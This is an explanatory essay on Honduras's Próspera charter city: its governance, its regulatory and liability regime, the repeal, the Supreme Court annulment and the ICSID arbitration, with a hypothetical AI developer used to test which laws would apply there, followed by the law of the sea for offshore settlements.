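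In return for these powers, each zone owes the state 12 per cent of the taxes it collects. Article 44 splits the money equally among the courts, projects chosen by Congress, projects chosen by the president's government, the country's municipalities and the armed forces. The state gets little from each company because Próspera's taxes are low. By Próspera's figures, companies there pay an effective tax of 1 per cent of their gross income. A company with a gross income of $1 million would pay the zone $10,000, of which Honduras would get $1,200.

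### How long was the promise meant to last?

Article 45 was meant to solve the commitment problem that had troubled Romer. Congress can change or repeal the Organic Law only by a two-thirds majority, and must also hold a referendum in any zone with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Even after a repeal, the law stays in force for investors and residents for at least ten years, or longer if their *legal stability agreements* provide for it. In these contracts, a state promises to keep applying certain laws for a fixed period.

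The developer, Honduras Próspera Inc., claims that Honduras guaranteed stability for 50 years, far more than ten. It makes this claim in its *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), a pleading to the World Bank body that handles disputes between investors and states. The 50-year figure is not in Article 45. The company relies on several layers of protection, including an investment treaty between Honduras and Kuwait. It argues that American investors are entitled to the same terms because CAFTA-DR, the trade treaty between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic, promises them treatment as good as that given to any other foreign investors.

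The company also has its own stability agreement, dated March 2021 and amended that November, ten days before a general election. The Organic Law lets a zone's Technical Secretary sign such agreements, and Próspera ZEDE records that the zone approved this one by its own resolutions. A critic could fairly object that the developer had helped choose the people who granted it the agreement. The developer could answer that CAMP, a Honduran state body, had appointed the Technical Secretary and approved the charter. Congress voted to repeal the Organic Law in 2022 and the Supreme Court ruled against the whole system in 2024, so the dispute over what Honduras owes is now before arbitrators.

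### Who governs Próspera?

CAMP certified the first piece of land on 29 December 2017, when the project was still called the Village of North Bay. It approved the charter in August 2018 at the Honduran embassy in Washington. The current version, Próspera ZEDE's *Amended and Restated Charter & Bylaws*, followed in September 2019.

Under the charter, residents will get most of their power to choose the governing council only when the zone is more densely populated, although its website says they have the right to choose a majority. The council has nine seats: one for the Technical Secretary, four for people chosen by the developer and four for people chosen by residents. Landowners pick two of the residents' four until the zone has 6,000 inhabitants per square kilometre, and until August 2025 they had one vote for every square metre they owned. The developer also nominates the Technical Secretary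 while the population is sparse. The website currently lists the Technical Secretary, the developer's four members and the landowners' two, but the two seats for ordinary residents are empty.

A new rule needs six of the council's nine votes, so the developer's four members can block it, and residents could not pass one alone even if they filled every seat open to them. The council also cannot hold a valid meeting without its secretary or the secretary's delegate, and the secretary is Brimen, the developer's chief executive. Brimen says the four seats protect long-term decisions from short-term politics. Few investors would pay for roads and pipes if the first few hundred arrivals could vote to triple the taxes. Once 10,000 people live in Próspera, every new rule must go to a vote on whether to repeal it, but the zone had only 255 physical residents at the last count.

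CAMP was supposed to provide outside supervision, but under the charter a statute takes effect if CAMP does not object within 60 days, and a more detailed regulation takes effect after 15. Próspera ZEDE's *Statutory Enactments* shows that the zone's laws on land titles, mortgage foreclosure and hazardous activities passed this way, while CAMP expressly approved the tax statute and the rules on private security. The zone still uses this procedure. Próspera ZEDE's *Regulation Establishing Lump Sum Tax Regime* (2025) went to CAMP on 13 November 2025, and the zone recorded it as approved 15 days later, more than three years after Congress voted to abolish the law that created CAMP.

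Disputes mostly go to private arbitrators. The Organic Law requires arbitration for contract and property cases unless both sides agree to go to court, and does not allow it for criminal cases or those involving children. Próspera's default forum is the Próspera Arbitration Center, whose senior judges include retired judges from Arizona. According to Brimen, local rules require it to settle many cases within 60 days, compared with an average of about 20 months in Honduran courts. But the centre is also one of the companies suing Honduras alongside the developer, and it is the default forum for residents' complaints against the zone. Residents can take disputes about the charter to the American Arbitration Association's international centre instead.

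Critics see the arrangement as a private government. *Ciudades burbuja* (García Rodríguez, 2018) calls the ZEDEs true micro-states and bubbles for a privileged population. An activist interviewed in Öku-Büro's *Governance becomes a service that is provided by a private entity* makes the complaint in its title. "Micro-state" goes too far for a place with no army, passports or foreign policy. The complaint about private government is harder to answer, because the charter requires a developer's consent for nearly every new rule.

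### How the developer makes money

A contractor called the *General Service Provider* runs most public services, under a contract that can last up to 50 years. It collects fees and a share of the zone's taxes, but is not allowed to run the police or the courts, or hold the zone's funds. Everyone who wants to live or do business in Próspera signs an *Agreement of Coexistence*, a contract with the zone that includes a background check. Most residents hold a free, limited online status. Full-time physical residents pay $260 a year if they are Honduran and $1,300 if they are foreign, according to Frazee's *Health Industry Regulation*, a guide for businesses in the zone.

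These fees are too small to pay for a city. If all 255 physical residents paid the foreign rate, they would bring in about $330,000 a year. The 483 registered companies, at the advertised $279 each, would add about $135,000. The developer stands to earn more from land. It bought a resort and has built flats, and it gains if the zone's rules attract people who want to live and work there. Its parent company has reportedly raised more than $100 million from investors, including Pronomos Capital, a fund that Patri Friedman founded to back new cities.

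### Choosing your own regulator

Próspera's basic civil law is the Roatán Common Law Code. The zone adopted it in 2018 from standard American summaries of judge-made law and from model business codes, so an American lawyer would recognise most of it. Ten industries, including health, finance, construction and energy, count as regulated. A firm in one of them has three options:

- It can follow the rules of Honduras or of an approved foreign jurisdiction, as if it were operating there. The list for health care has 34 of these, from the United States and Japan to Dubai and El Salvador.
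- It can follow rules written for Próspera, including rules that the firm has proposed itself.
- It can choose neither, in which case it works under common law but pays triple damages for any injury it causes. Its owners and directors are personally liable too.

Frazee's *Petition for Optimal Regulation* explains how a firm proposes its own rules. The firm must present the full text at a public council meeting and identify the foreign rules or principles behind it. It must also suggest an objective way to measure whether the rules work, and promise to cover the zone's costs if approval leads to a lawsuit. The wording has to be general enough for competitors to use. While the council decides, the firm can already operate under its own draft without risking triple damages.

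In theory, the fear of paying for harm can replace inspectors. If a clinic's negligence cost a patient $100,000, the clinic would owe $300,000 plus legal fees under the third option, so it has a strong reason to be careful even without detailed rules. But a company can only pay what it has. Health professionals must carry insurance of $500,000 a year, which two such patients would use up. The owners' liability does not fully cover the rest, because Próspera's *Agriculture Construction Food Industry*, which describes the same option for builders and farmers, limits it to their investment or their past year's pay.

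Minicircle, a biotech start-up from Texas, is the best-known example of a company drawn by these rules. It offers a DNA injection that makes the body produce more follistatin, a protein that helps muscles grow, and promotes the treatment as a way to slow ageing. The US Food and Drug Administration has not approved it. To sell it in the United States, Minicircle would need permission to test it on people and would then have to complete a series of trials. In Próspera the company could take paying customers, at a reported price of about $25,000. One customer was Bryan Johnson, an American entrepreneur known for his expensive efforts to stay young, who had the injection in 2023. Supporters argue that medicine could move faster this way, with informed adults taking the risk. But no large controlled trial has shown that the injection slows ageing, and a clinic that already has paying customers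 has less reason to run one.

Other firms followed. Próspera's *e-Gov Portal* advertises Infinita City, a hub for longevity companies in the zone. Infinita City claims to have more than 150 start-ups in its programme and to have helped them raise over $20 million. The zone remains small. Brimen counted 2,399 residents in March 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, but only about one in nine lived there physically. The rest were *e-residents*, who can register a company or sign contracts under Próspera's law from anywhere. The local school had 53 pupils.

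### Which rules would bind an AI developer there?

A hypothetical company, Reef Labs, registers in Próspera as a full-time resident. It plans to train a large AI model in its own data centre on Roatán, with its own power plant, and sell access to customers abroad. This example assumes that the ZEDE system works as intended.

Honduras's constitution and treaties are at the top of the hierarchy. Neither specifically limits training a model. If Honduras joined a treaty on AI, the treaty would rank above all of Próspera's rules, and the zone's council could not set it aside.

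The Organic Law would cause an immediate problem because it requires Hondurans to make up at least 90 per cent of a firm's staff and receive at least 85 per cent of its wages. If Reef Labs hired ten foreign researchers at $500,000 each, it would need 90 Honduran employees earning about $315,000 on average. Reef Labs could ask for an exception, but Congress would have to approve it. It would be simpler to employ the researchers through a sister company in another country, but that would bring them back under that country's law.

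Honduran criminal law would also apply, so Reef Labs could not use its model to commit fraud, for example. Ordinary Honduran regulation would not apply, because Article 41 leaves it out. If Congress passed a normal licensing law for AI, it would not apply in the zone unless two-thirds of the deputies agreed to amend the Organic Law. But Congress could make it a *crime* to train a very large model without a licence. On a plain reading of Article 41, that law would bind Reef Labs from the start, though the company might argue that its stability agreement protected it.

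Próspera's own rules would not require Reef Labs to test its model before release, nor would they limit how powerful the model could be. Frazee's *Regulated Industries* lists computer manufacturing and electricity generation, but not software or AI, so Reef Labs would have to choose a set of rules for its power plant but not for its model. The zone's Hazard Precaution Statute covers abnormally dangerous activities, defined mainly by reference to radioactive, biological and chemical materials restricted by treaty. It might apply if the company opened a laboratory to work with viruses, but probably not if its model could explain how to make a virus more dangerous.

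If the model harmed someone, the victim could bring a claim under the common-law code, normally before the zone's arbitrators. Reef Labs would not face triple damages, because AI is not a regulated industry. It would have to carry only the general minimum of $20,000 in insurance, while a doctor in the zone must carry $500,000. If an error cost a foreign hospital $10 million, the loss would be 500 times the required coverage. Próspera therefore frees AI developers from detailed rules without adding the extra liability that is supposed to replace them.

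The zone would also find it hard to tighten its rules later. A new statute on AI would need six council votes, including at least one from the developer's members. Reef Labs could then object that its Agreement of Coexistence protects full-time residents from adverse changes in the law. The charter also allows the zone to shield a firm from financial claims by other Honduran authorities if the firm relied in good faith on a Próspera rule or permit.

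None of this would bind other countries, and Reef Labs would also depend on a legal status that Honduras now disputes. Próspera's *Legal Stability Disclosure and Disclaimer* (2025) warns that the repeal and the court ruling have created significant uncertainty about companies, contracts and property in the zone.

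## What happened when Honduras turned against Próspera?

Honduras repealed the law behind Próspera in April 2022, and in September 2024 its Supreme Court ruled that the law had never been valid. The zone still operates, and its developer is suing the state for as much as $10.7 billion, according to newspaper reports. In 2026 a Honduran ministry signed an agreement with the zone, and two months later the state's lawyers filed a criminal complaint against the man who had signed for the zone.

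### The repeal

The zones were already in political trouble in 2021. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an article that strongly opposes the zones, reports that Congress widened their tax exemptions in May and the Supreme Court set up a special jurisdiction for them in June. In July the rector of the national university asked the Supreme Court to strike down the Organic Law. Many Hondurans also associated the zones with President Juan Orlando Hernández, whose allies sat on CAMP, the zones' oversight committee. An American court later sentenced Hernández to 45 years in prison for drug trafficking, and President Trump pardoned him in December 2025. Xiomara Castro promised to abolish the zones and won the presidential election of November 2021.

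Congress passed two decrees in April 2022. Decree 33 repealed the Organic Law with immediate effect, and Castro signed it on 26 April. Decree 32 was meant to remove the zones from the constitution. Reuters reported that the vote was unanimous, so even the National Party, which had created the zones, voted to end them. But Congress never held the second vote that a constitutional amendment needs. The constitution therefore still provided for zones, but no statute set out how they should work.

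The developer, Honduras Próspera Inc., thought the ten-year protection in Article 45 of the Organic Law would shield Próspera from the repeal until at least April 2032. It complains that the Castro government would never say whether it accepted this. The company and two affiliates asked for consultations in June 2022 and gave formal notice of a claim in September. Both letters seem to have gone unanswered, and in December the three companies filed for arbitration at ICSID, the World Bank body that handles disputes between foreign investors and states.

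### The Supreme Court's ruling

Meanwhile, the courts were considering the university's challenge. In February 2024, a majority of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber found the whole ZEDE system unconstitutional. Because the chamber was not unanimous, the case went to the full court, which reached the same conclusion on 20 September 2024. The official gazette published the ruling that November.

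The court annulled the system *ex tunc*, or from the beginning. An ordinary repeal ends a law on a certain date and leaves earlier transactions alone. If a city scraps its taxi licences in June, a driver's work in May is still legal. An annulment *ex tunc* treats the licences as if the city had never had the power to issue them. This was much worse for Próspera than the repeal, because Article 45 protected investors only if the law that contained it was valid. If that law was never valid, the Technical Secretary who signed the developer's *legal stability agreement* had no authority to do so.

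Honduras's constitution forbids Congress to amend certain articles, including those on the form of government and the national territory. A court can therefore strike down a constitutional amendment for going too far, which courts do not usually do. The zones' predecessors, the REDs, were struck down on the same principles in 2012. *Próspera* (Pineda, 2026), an opinion piece for the Honduran station Radio Progreso, summarises the 2024 ruling as a finding that the zones' autonomy affected essential elements of the country's territorial organisation, justice system and economy. The court also adopted Congress's reasons for the repeal as its own.

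Honduras Próspera Inc. disputes the ruling. It says Castro's side lacked the votes to ratify Decree 32 and turned to a "stacked" court instead, that the procedure was irregular, and that a retroactive annulment goes against basic principles of Honduran law. It also points out that the Supreme Court upheld the same system in 2014, three years before the company applied for a zone.

The argument about 2014 is the best of these, because a ruling from the country's highest court is about the best assurance an investor can get that a law is constitutional. But the complaint about a stacked court applies at least as well to the judges who gave that ruling, since Congress had dismissed four of their predecessors after they voted against the REDs. The company's founders chose to build on a legal structure that one Supreme Court had rejected and a reshaped one had approved. They could reasonably expect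 Honduras to keep its word, but could also see that a future court might side with the judges of 2012.

### What the investors claim

Three American companies brought the case, ARB/23/2: Honduras Próspera Inc., the subsidiary that develops its land, and the Próspera Arbitration Center. They could sue because Honduras had agreed in advance, in its trade treaty with the United States (CAFTA-DR), that American investors could take it to arbitration. The investors chose one of the three arbitrators, and ICSID's Secretary-General appointed the other two. Honduras tried to disqualify one of the arbitrators in February 2024, which stopped the proceedings for almost six months before ICSID rejected the request.

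The investors set out their full case in an October 2025 memorial. They make three claims under the treaty and also allege breaches of the stability agreement and Próspera's charter.

The investors' broadest claim is that Honduras denied them *fair and equitable treatment*. Honduras created the zones, advertised them abroad, approved this one and promised that the rules would last. The investors say this gave them a *legitimate expectation* of at least 50 years to build the zone and profit from it. They also describe the repeal, the court ruling and the Castro government's public attacks on them as arbitrary and harassing. But CAFTA-DR ties fair treatment to the minimum standard that customary international law gives foreigners, and states regularly argue that this standard does not stop them from changing their laws. Still, the investors have a stronger case than a company that merely hoped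 for stable taxes, because Honduras had put its promises in a statute.

The 50-year figure depends on a more unusual claim, based on the treaty between Honduras and Kuwait. According to the memorial, Article 16 of that treaty gives Kuwaiti investors 50 years of legal stability. Under the *most-favoured-nation* clause in CAFTA-DR, Honduras promises to treat American investors as well as those from any other country. The investors say this entitles them to the same 50 years, and that Honduras broke its promise when it repealed the law after less than nine.

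The investors need the Kuwaiti treaty because their own contract may not protect them for 50 years. According to ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025), the tribunal's first substantial ruling in the case, the stability agreement runs until 15 January 2064 or until ten years after a repeal of the Organic Law, whichever comes first. On a plain reading, the contract's general protection ends in April 2032. But the contract lists the Kuwaiti guarantee among the treaty rights it protects, so the investors can argue that the longer period applies through the contract.

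Lawyers disagree about how much an investor can borrow in this way. The clause in CAFTA-DR compares investors "in like circumstances". If no Kuwaiti company in a ZEDE has ever been treated better than Próspera, Honduras could argue that there is no such investor to compare the Americans with. The Americans would reply that a binding promise is itself a form of treatment, whether or not anyone has used it.

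The third treaty claim, *expropriation*, is conditional. The investors say that if Honduras maintains that their rights under the ZEDE system no longer exist, it has taken their property without paying for it. They have to put it this way because nobody has evicted them, and they concede in their memorial that Honduras has "still stop[ped] short" of making the zone or its developer cease operating. They say they have nevertheless been harmed by interference with the zone's operations and by the loss of lenders and tenants frightened off by the dispute.

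### How Honduras defends itself

Honduras began with a procedural defence. The investors had never challenged the repeal in a Honduran court, and Honduras said they had to exhaust these *local remedies* before going to ICSID. It relied on the 1988 decree by which it had ratified the ICSID convention. A paragraph in that decree required investors to use the country's administrative and judicial channels first.

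Honduras had put this condition in a paragraph between the last article of the convention and the signatures. The tribunal counted that placement against Honduras and found no evidence that it had ever notified ICSID of the condition. The wording was also ambiguous. It could be a condition on every future case, or only an instruction to Honduran officials to ask for such a condition when they negotiated treaties. CAFTA-DR contains no such condition. Honduras apparently hadn't raised the point in four earlier ICSID cases, and first raised it in a letter of May 2023, five months after the investors filed. The investors also argued that Honduran courts would have been useless to them. On 26 February 2025 the tribunal rejected the objection, and the case went ahead.

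By then Honduras had left ICSID. It gave notice in February 2024, and its departure took effect that August. This did not stop the Próspera case, because under the ICSID convention a state that leaves is still bound by consent it gave earlier. American investors could also still bring new claims, because CAFTA-DR allows arbitration under the rules of UNCITRAL, a United Nations commission on trade law. Honduras acknowledged that its local-remedies objection would not have applied if the Próspera investors had chosen that route.

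Honduras argues that the stability agreement does not bind the republic. The Supreme Court's ruling supports this, because an official acting under a void law cannot commit the state to anything. A Honduran judge would probably accept that argument. International arbitrators are less likely to, since a state cannot normally use its own law to excuse a breach of a treaty. In *Kardassopoulos v. Georgia*, decided in 2007, Georgia argued that contracts with a Greek investor were void because the state companies that signed them had exceeded their powers. The tribunal held that the investor had been entitled to rely on Georgia's conduct. Honduras can answer that its own case raises a more serious question, which is whether a government may hand over police powers, courts and taxation in a way that no later government can undo.

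The strongest political argument on Honduras's side is that elections lose much of their point if a government can protect an unpopular policy for half a century by signing contracts before it loses office. Voters had elected a president who promised to end the zones, and every deputy present backed the repeal. The investors call this position "an archaic notion of sovereignty", under which a state cannot be held even to its own commitments. Such a rule would leave poor countries with the commitment problem that Romer described. Both arguments have force, and the length of the promise matters a good deal in choosing between them, because a ten-year promise binds two or three governments, while a fifty-year promise binds people who were not born when Congress voted.

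In March 2026 the tribunal refused Honduras's request for a separate first stage on jurisdiction, so it will hear that question together with the merits. A separate stage can end a case early. In another ICSID case, the Mexican company JLL Capital sought $460 million from Honduras, and Honduras told the Próspera tribunal that the arbitrators in that case had agreed to consider jurisdiction first. In October 2026 they ruled that they lacked jurisdiction, as Sarmiento (2026) reported in *Honduras se libra de pagar $460 millones a JLL Capital*. That ruling does not bind the Próspera tribunal. The cases also differ in that Próspera is suing under CAFTA-DR, which a Mexican company cannot do because Mexico never joined the treaty.

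### How much money is at stake?

Press figures for the claim differ by a factor of nearly seven. The investors first claimed about $10.7 billion, and the memorial of October 2025 puts the average value of the developer's business plan at $10.6 billion. Newspapers reported a claim of $1.6 billion in April 2026, but El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) still used the $10.7 billion figure that June.

The most likely explanation is that the larger figures describe what the project might have become, while the smaller one describes what the investors say they lost. The memorial covers the "intrinsic value" of the financial plan and the damages under separate headings. To calculate the damages, consultants from Berkeley Research Group estimated what the business would have been worth if Honduras had kept its promises and subtracted what it is worth now.

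Such an estimate depends heavily on how much it allows for risk. Suppose the plan forecasts a profit of $1 billion in 20 years. A buyer who wants a return of 10 per cent a year would pay about $149 million for it today. A buyer who thinks the project is risky and wants 20 per cent would pay only $26 million. Próspera had 255 physical residents at its last count, so nearly all of its projected value is far in the future, and slightly different assumptions can change the total by billions.

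A bill for $10.7 billion would come to about $1,000 for each person in Honduras, while $1.6 billion would be about $150. The investors also want interest and *moral damages*, which compensate for harm such as injury to reputation. Even the smaller claim is well over ten times the roughly $100 million that the developer's parent company has reportedly raised. A business can be worth more than people have invested in it, so the claim isn't necessarily unfair, but a tribunal may hesitate to award so much for a city that is still mostly unbuilt.

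### A ministry signs an agreement

Nasry Asfura of the National Party became president in January 2026. In March his government began the process of rejoining ICSID. It formalised the return on 17 July, according to ABC Color's *Honduras formaliza su regreso a organismo de arbitraje de inversiones* (2026), and membership resumed on 16 August. El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026) reports that the government hoped to regain foreign investors' confidence, and that the head of the central bank said membership "serves to have clear rules".

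On the same day as the ICSID ratification, the secretary for economic development, Eddy Ordóñez, signed an agreement with Jorge Colindres, the Technical Secretary of Próspera. Pineda says the agreement recognises the zone as an intermediary with international investors. Próspera is to promote investment in energy, tourism, property, creative industries and data centres, including at Satuyé, in the mainland port city of La Ceiba. The developer decided in 2018 to extend the zone to that site.

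Pineda concludes that Próspera will now represent Honduras in economic matters. This probably goes too far, because introducing investors to a country does not amount to speaking for it. Pineda's other question is harder to answer: why is President Asfura giving legitimacy to a zone that the Supreme Court has declared unconstitutional? A defender of the agreement could say that the companies in Próspera exist whatever the court thinks of their legal status, that they own land and employ people, and that a government facing a claim for billions has good reason to talk with them. But a minister cannot, by signing an agreement, restore the zone's law, which Congress has repealed and the Supreme Court has annulled.

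The data centres are the closest Próspera has come to the AI business. A data centre can be anything from a hall of ordinary web servers to a site that could train a large model, which would need far more electricity and far more expensive chips. A lender asked to finance such a site would want to know whose law governed the lease, and in 2026 Honduras was giving two conflicting answers.

Other companies accepted the uncertainty. Two weeks before the ministry's agreement, Honduras Próspera had announced a biotechnology partnership with a subsidiary of the German firm Merck KGaA, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026). Such a partnership commits a large company to much less than a data center would.

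### A prosecutor and a charge of treason

The truce, if it was one, lasted two months. In September 2026 Próspera swore in Alberto Hernández Franks as its "civil prosecutor". The Organic Law had allowed zones to run their own prosecution service, so the appointment made sense if that law still protected Próspera. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, however, a private company's zone had appointed a public official without legal authority.

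Dagoberto Aspra, the attorney general, took the second view. Congress elects the attorney general, whose office represents the state in court and is defending it in the arbitration. Aspra's office had been considering talks with Próspera to resolve the dispute (Lopez, 2026, *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*), but the appointment pushed it towards legal action. Within days it filed a criminal complaint against Hernández Franks and Colindres for treason and usurping public functions. The complaint's legal basis is that no appointment made under the system is valid, because the court annulled the system from its origin (Quintero, 2026, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*).

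A complaint asks the Public Ministry, which handles criminal prosecutions in Honduras, to investigate and decide whether to bring charges. Opponents of the REDs had earlier accused President Lobo, the head of Congress and 126 deputies of treason, and the zones went ahead anyway. Unlike that accusation, this complaint comes from the state's own lawyers and is supported by a Supreme Court ruling.

It also puts Honduras in an awkward position before the arbitrators. In July the economy ministry dealt with Colindres as the head of an institution, but in September the attorney general said that Colindres had no lawful office to hold. The investors already accuse Honduras of inconsistency and harassment, and they can cite both events as evidence. Honduras can reply that Próspera provoked the complaint, since the zone had operated for years without a prosecutor and had no pressing need for one during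 a lawsuit.

Próspera responded on 22 September by proposing talks with the attorney general's office and other institutions, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). The National Anti-Corruption Council had suggested something similar a few days earlier. Its director treated the court ruling as the starting point and wanted to discuss what remained to be settled, according to Sarmiento's *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE* (2026). Talks on that basis would be about how to wind the zone up or move it under ordinary law, but Próspera has so far behaved as if it had a right to continue. Some opponents had no patience for talks. Flores's *Próspera* (2026), also for Radio Progreso, has a title that refers to impunity for those at the top and repression for those below.

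As of December 2026, the Honduran courts' position is that Próspera has no valid basis in Honduran law. The investor guide *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) calls the special zones "legally void". Próspera still registers companies, collects fees and signs contracts. The criminal complaint is with the prosecutors. The arbitration is unresolved, and the attorney general had expected the tribunal to visit Roatán and La Ceiba in October to inspect what the investors had built.

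### The neighbours and the workers

The developer told Honduras in 2017 that it had secured 188 acres between Pristine Bay, a resort, and Crawfish Rock, a village of mostly Black, English-speaking islanders. It was negotiating for another 350 acres around them. Honduras Próspera Inc. says that neighbouring communities supported it in 2018 and 2019 and that it has invested in them since.

The village council of Crawfish Rock has nevertheless opposed the zone since 2020, chiefly because it fears for the village's land. Próspera had promised to refuse expropriated land, but the Organic Law contains an expropriation clause and the company wants to triple the project's size, so families living beside it have reason to worry. Villagers disagree about the zone, and some have worked for Próspera. People may well welcome a new employer but still object when they learn that it will also write the laws.

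The villagers' main fear was expropriation, and the repeal and the court ruling removed the legal basis for it. That fear would return if the investors won back everything they want, including the old legal framework. The villagers are not parties to the arbitration. In January 2025 the tribunal received three applications from outsiders to submit arguments, and refused them for the time being. The United States, Guatemala and the Dominican Republic, as members of CAFTA-DR, had sent representatives to the hearing a month before.

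On the mainland, the dispute is about consultation. The Garífuna are an Afro-Indigenous people who have lived on Honduras's Caribbean coast since 1797, and Satuyé was the chief who led their ancestors against the British on St Vincent. Pineda describes the Satuyé site as Indigenous territory and says that the July agreement opened it to investment without prior consultation. Honduras has ratified the International Labour Organization's Convention 169, which requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples about measures that may affect them directly. This duty belongs to the state, so a developer could not fulfil it by meeting with residents. Pineda also expects hotels, housing and industry to compete with local people for water and power. These are not plentiful around La Ceiba, and data centres use a lot of both.

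The people who work in the zone have the most to lose from a sudden closure. Most of them are Hondurans, because the Organic Law required it. The public hears about them mainly from the developer, which has an interest in presenting them as supporters. Legal uncertainty hurts them too. If a company in Próspera dismisses a cleaner and refuses to pay what it owes, the contract may send the dispute to the zone's arbitrators, whose authority the Supreme Court has removed. A Honduran labour court would apply national law, but the company may never have registered with the national authorities. Provided the employer stayed, such a worker would probably be better off if the zone moved to ordinary Honduran law than if it closed or its legal status remained unresolved.

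More broadly, Pineda argues that millions of Hondurans are waiting for hospitals, schools, roads and drinking water, and that the country needs investment in farming, public energy and small businesses rather than privileges for a few very rich foreigners. The developer answers that the zone was meant to bring in money that would not otherwise have come to Honduras. Próspera is too small and too young to settle the question, and the dispute has made it impossible to know how the zone would have grown without a hostile government.

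### What an award can and cannot do

The investors' first request is for restitution, which would return them to their position before 2022. They are unlikely to get it in a form that preserves the zone. Under CAFTA-DR, a tribunal can order only money or the return of property, and if it orders the latter, it must let the state pay instead. It cannot order the Honduran Congress to pass the Organic Law again or the Supreme Court to reverse its ruling.

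If the investors won money at ICSID, Honduras would have no ordinary appeal, and more than 150 countries have agreed to enforce such awards as if they were final judgments of their own courts. The investors could try to seize Honduras's commercial property abroad, though embassies and military equipment would normally be immune. Collecting can take years. Crystallex, a Canadian mining company, won more than $1 billion from Venezuela in 2016 and spent most of the next decade in American courts trying to collect it from the parent of an oil company that Venezuela controlled. Wanting to borrow abroad gives Honduras more reason to settle.

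The threat of an arbitration award may already have protected Próspera. Castro's government denounced the zone for almost four years but never sent the police to close it. One possible reason is that the investors' expropriation claim was conditional, and closing the zone could have let them claim that expropriation had already happened. The government may also have had more urgent problems than a small settlement on Roatán. But a lawyer advising Honduras would have warned that each new step against the zone could increase the award.

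This protection is worth something and has lasted longer than many people expected, but it is quite narrow. It covers only the claimants, so a tenant such as Reef Labs, the hypothetical AI company on Roatán, would get no share of the developer's award. Reef Labs would need its own claim, which it would have only if its owners came from a country with a suitable treaty. An American company would also depend on CAFTA-DR, a treaty that the US government helped write and whose members can jointly issue interpretations that bind tribunals. A company that moved to Honduras to escape US rules would therefore rely partly on the US government for its protection.

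Compensation also comes too late to keep a project running. The investors filed their claim in December 2022 and had no award four years later. If Honduras cut the power to a data centre during a training run, or customs officers held a shipment of replacement chips, the developer could claim for the loss and might be paid in the 2030s. By then its competitors would have released several generations of better models.

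## Which law applies to a settlement at sea?

Próspera's investors could lose their legal system because Honduras had granted it and could revoke it. A settlement at sea would avoid that risk only where no state had authority over it, and the law of the sea leaves few such places. Most of that law is in the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a 1982 treaty with about 170 parties. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts most of its rules as customary law.

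### From the coast to the high seas

The convention's zones start from a baseline, usually the low-water line along the coast, and run outward in nautical miles of 1.85 kilometres each.

The *territorial sea* extends to 12 nautical miles. The coastal state has sovereignty over the water, the seabed and the air above, almost as it does on land. The main exception is *innocent passage*, the right of foreign ships to sail through without permission if they keep moving and do not threaten the coastal state's peace or security.

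The *exclusive economic zone* (EEZ) extends to 200 nautical miles. The coastal state lacks full sovereignty there, but under Article 56 it controls the fish, oil, wind power and other resources, and has jurisdiction over "the establishment and use of artificial islands, installations and structures". Under Article 60, only the coastal state may build an artificial island in its zone or allow someone else to. Its jurisdiction over the island is exclusive and covers customs, taxes, health, safety and immigration. The founders of a fixed town 150 miles offshore would therefore depend on a host state's consent, much as Próspera did.

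The *continental shelf* is the seabed off a coast, out to at least 200 nautical miles, and to 350 or occasionally more where the underwater edge of the continent lies further out. The coastal state's rights over the shelf don't extend to the water above it. Article 80 applies the rules of Article 60 to artificial islands on the shelf, so a tower standing on the seabed 250 miles out may need the coastal state's permission even though ships around it are on the high seas.

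The *high seas* begin where the economic zones end. Article 87 lists the freedoms that states have there, including freedom to "construct artificial islands and other installations permitted under international law". These freedoms belong to states, so a private group of seasteaders would need a state to back it. Article 89 also bars any state from trying to "subject any part of the high seas to its sovereignty", so a state cannot give a company ownership of any part of them.

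### Why a platform does not become a country

Building an island does not create new national waters. Article 121 of the United Nations convention defines an island as "a naturally formed area of land" that stays above water at high tide. An artificial island has no territorial sea, and the coastal state can set only a safety zone around it, normally of up to 500 metres. The law professor James Grimmelmann gives the reason for such limits in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012), a history of the best-known sea platform. Without them, a state could put a platform at the edge of its waters, measure a new territorial sea from it, and repeat the process indefinitely.

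A floating settlement can also register as a ship. Under Article 92, a ship on the high seas is subject to the "exclusive jurisdiction" of its flag state, so the officers of other states normally need that state's permission to board. In return, Article 94 requires the flag state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over matters such as safety, crewing and working conditions.

Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands all register ships that belong to foreigners. Such registrations, known as *flags of convenience*, usually come with low taxes and a light administrative burden. The convention requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but other states cannot ignore a registration just because they think the link is weak.

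A ship with no flag has much less legal protection. Article 110 lets a warship board a foreign ship on the high seas only on a few grounds, such as reasonable suspicion of piracy or slave trading. Having no nationality is another. Governments disagree about what the boarding party may do next. The United States applies its drug-trafficking laws to stateless ships anywhere on the high seas, while others think a state needs some further link, such as a suspect who is one of its citizens. Either way, the ship has no flag state to protest on its behalf.

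A flag from an unrecognised country is unlikely to help. In 1987 an American radio engineer, Allan Weiner, broadcast without a licence from the *Sarah*, a Honduran-flagged ship off Long Island, and the authorities arrested him after five days. He returned in 1988 under the flag of Sealand, a self-declared principality on a platform off the English coast. The US government obtained and served a restraining order within three days of the first broadcast. The case is only limited evidence about Sealand's flag, because Weiner had also registered the ship in Maine and the court could treat it as American. But no government defended the ship's right to fly Sealand's flag.

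### The same platform in three places

Suppose a company wants to put 200 people and a data centre on a steel platform. It could fix the platform to the seabed, or build it as a ship and fly a flag of convenience. The table shows which state would have the main powers at three distances from the nearest coast.

| Position | Who may board it? | Who licenses it? | Who taxes it? | Who can remove it? |
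|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 miles, fixed | Coastal state | Coastal state | Coastal state | Coastal state |
| 5 miles, ship | Coastal state | Coastal state for the mooring, flag state for the ship | Coastal state and flag state | Coastal state |
| 100 miles, fixed | Coastal state | Coastal state | Coastal state | Coastal state |
| 100 miles, ship | Flag state; coastal state over resources and some pollution; any state's warship on an Article 110 ground | Flag state | Flag state | Coastal state, if the ship violates its rights in the zone or counts as an installation |
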